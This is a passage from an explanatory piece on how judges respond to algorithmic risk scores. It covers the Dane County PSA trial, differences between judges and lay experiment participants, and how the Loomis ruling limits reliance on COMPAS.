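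The Dane County trial is the most direct evidence here from a real judge, who saw risk scores from the Public Safety Assessment in even-numbered cases and no scores in odd-numbered ones. Kosuke Imai and colleagues, who analysed the trial, reported that seeing the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Because the trial involved only one judge, it can't show how others would respond. It also compared having a score with not having one, so it doesn't show the effect of adding an accuracy figure or false positive rate.

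Observational studies cited by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that judges and other court staff differ in how they use risk assessments. Garrett and Monahan found pronounced differences between judges, and Christin found that practitioners often found ways to minimise the influence of algorithms on their daily work. Telling judges how accurate the scores are will probably change little for any who already ignore them, unless it gives them a reason to start paying attention.

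### From lay people to judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay participants because judges differ in their experience of risk tools, their caseloads and their local attitudes to jail, which would have made it harder to isolate the effect of the advice. The results may therefore not apply to judges.

Several differences could make judges less responsive than the participants. Judges have made many similar decisions and may trust their own judgement more, whether or not it is better. They also know more about each defendant than participants could learn from a few lines of text, and some of that information may justify overruling a tool. But judges could also be more responsive, because a judge who releases someone against a tool's advice may fear public criticism or losing an election if that person commits a serious crime. The large effect of paying people to agree with the program suggests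 that such pressure could matter more than any accuracy figure.

Participants in the experiments also predicted reoffending, while a judge decides whether to detain someone. Two judges who agree that a defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending may still disagree about bail, because they weigh a wrongful detention and a new crime differently. Being told an error rate might therefore change a judge's decision without changing her prediction, and an experiment that records only predictions would not detect this.

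The law may also prevent judges from using accuracy figures in the way experimenters expect. A Wisconsin judge who always followed a tool at sentencing because it was more accurate than she was would breach the *Loomis* limits. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack also concurred, stressing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Under that rule, a judge can use an accuracy figure only to decide how much weight to give the score among the other evidence. A measure such as the switch fraction may not pick up such small adjustments.
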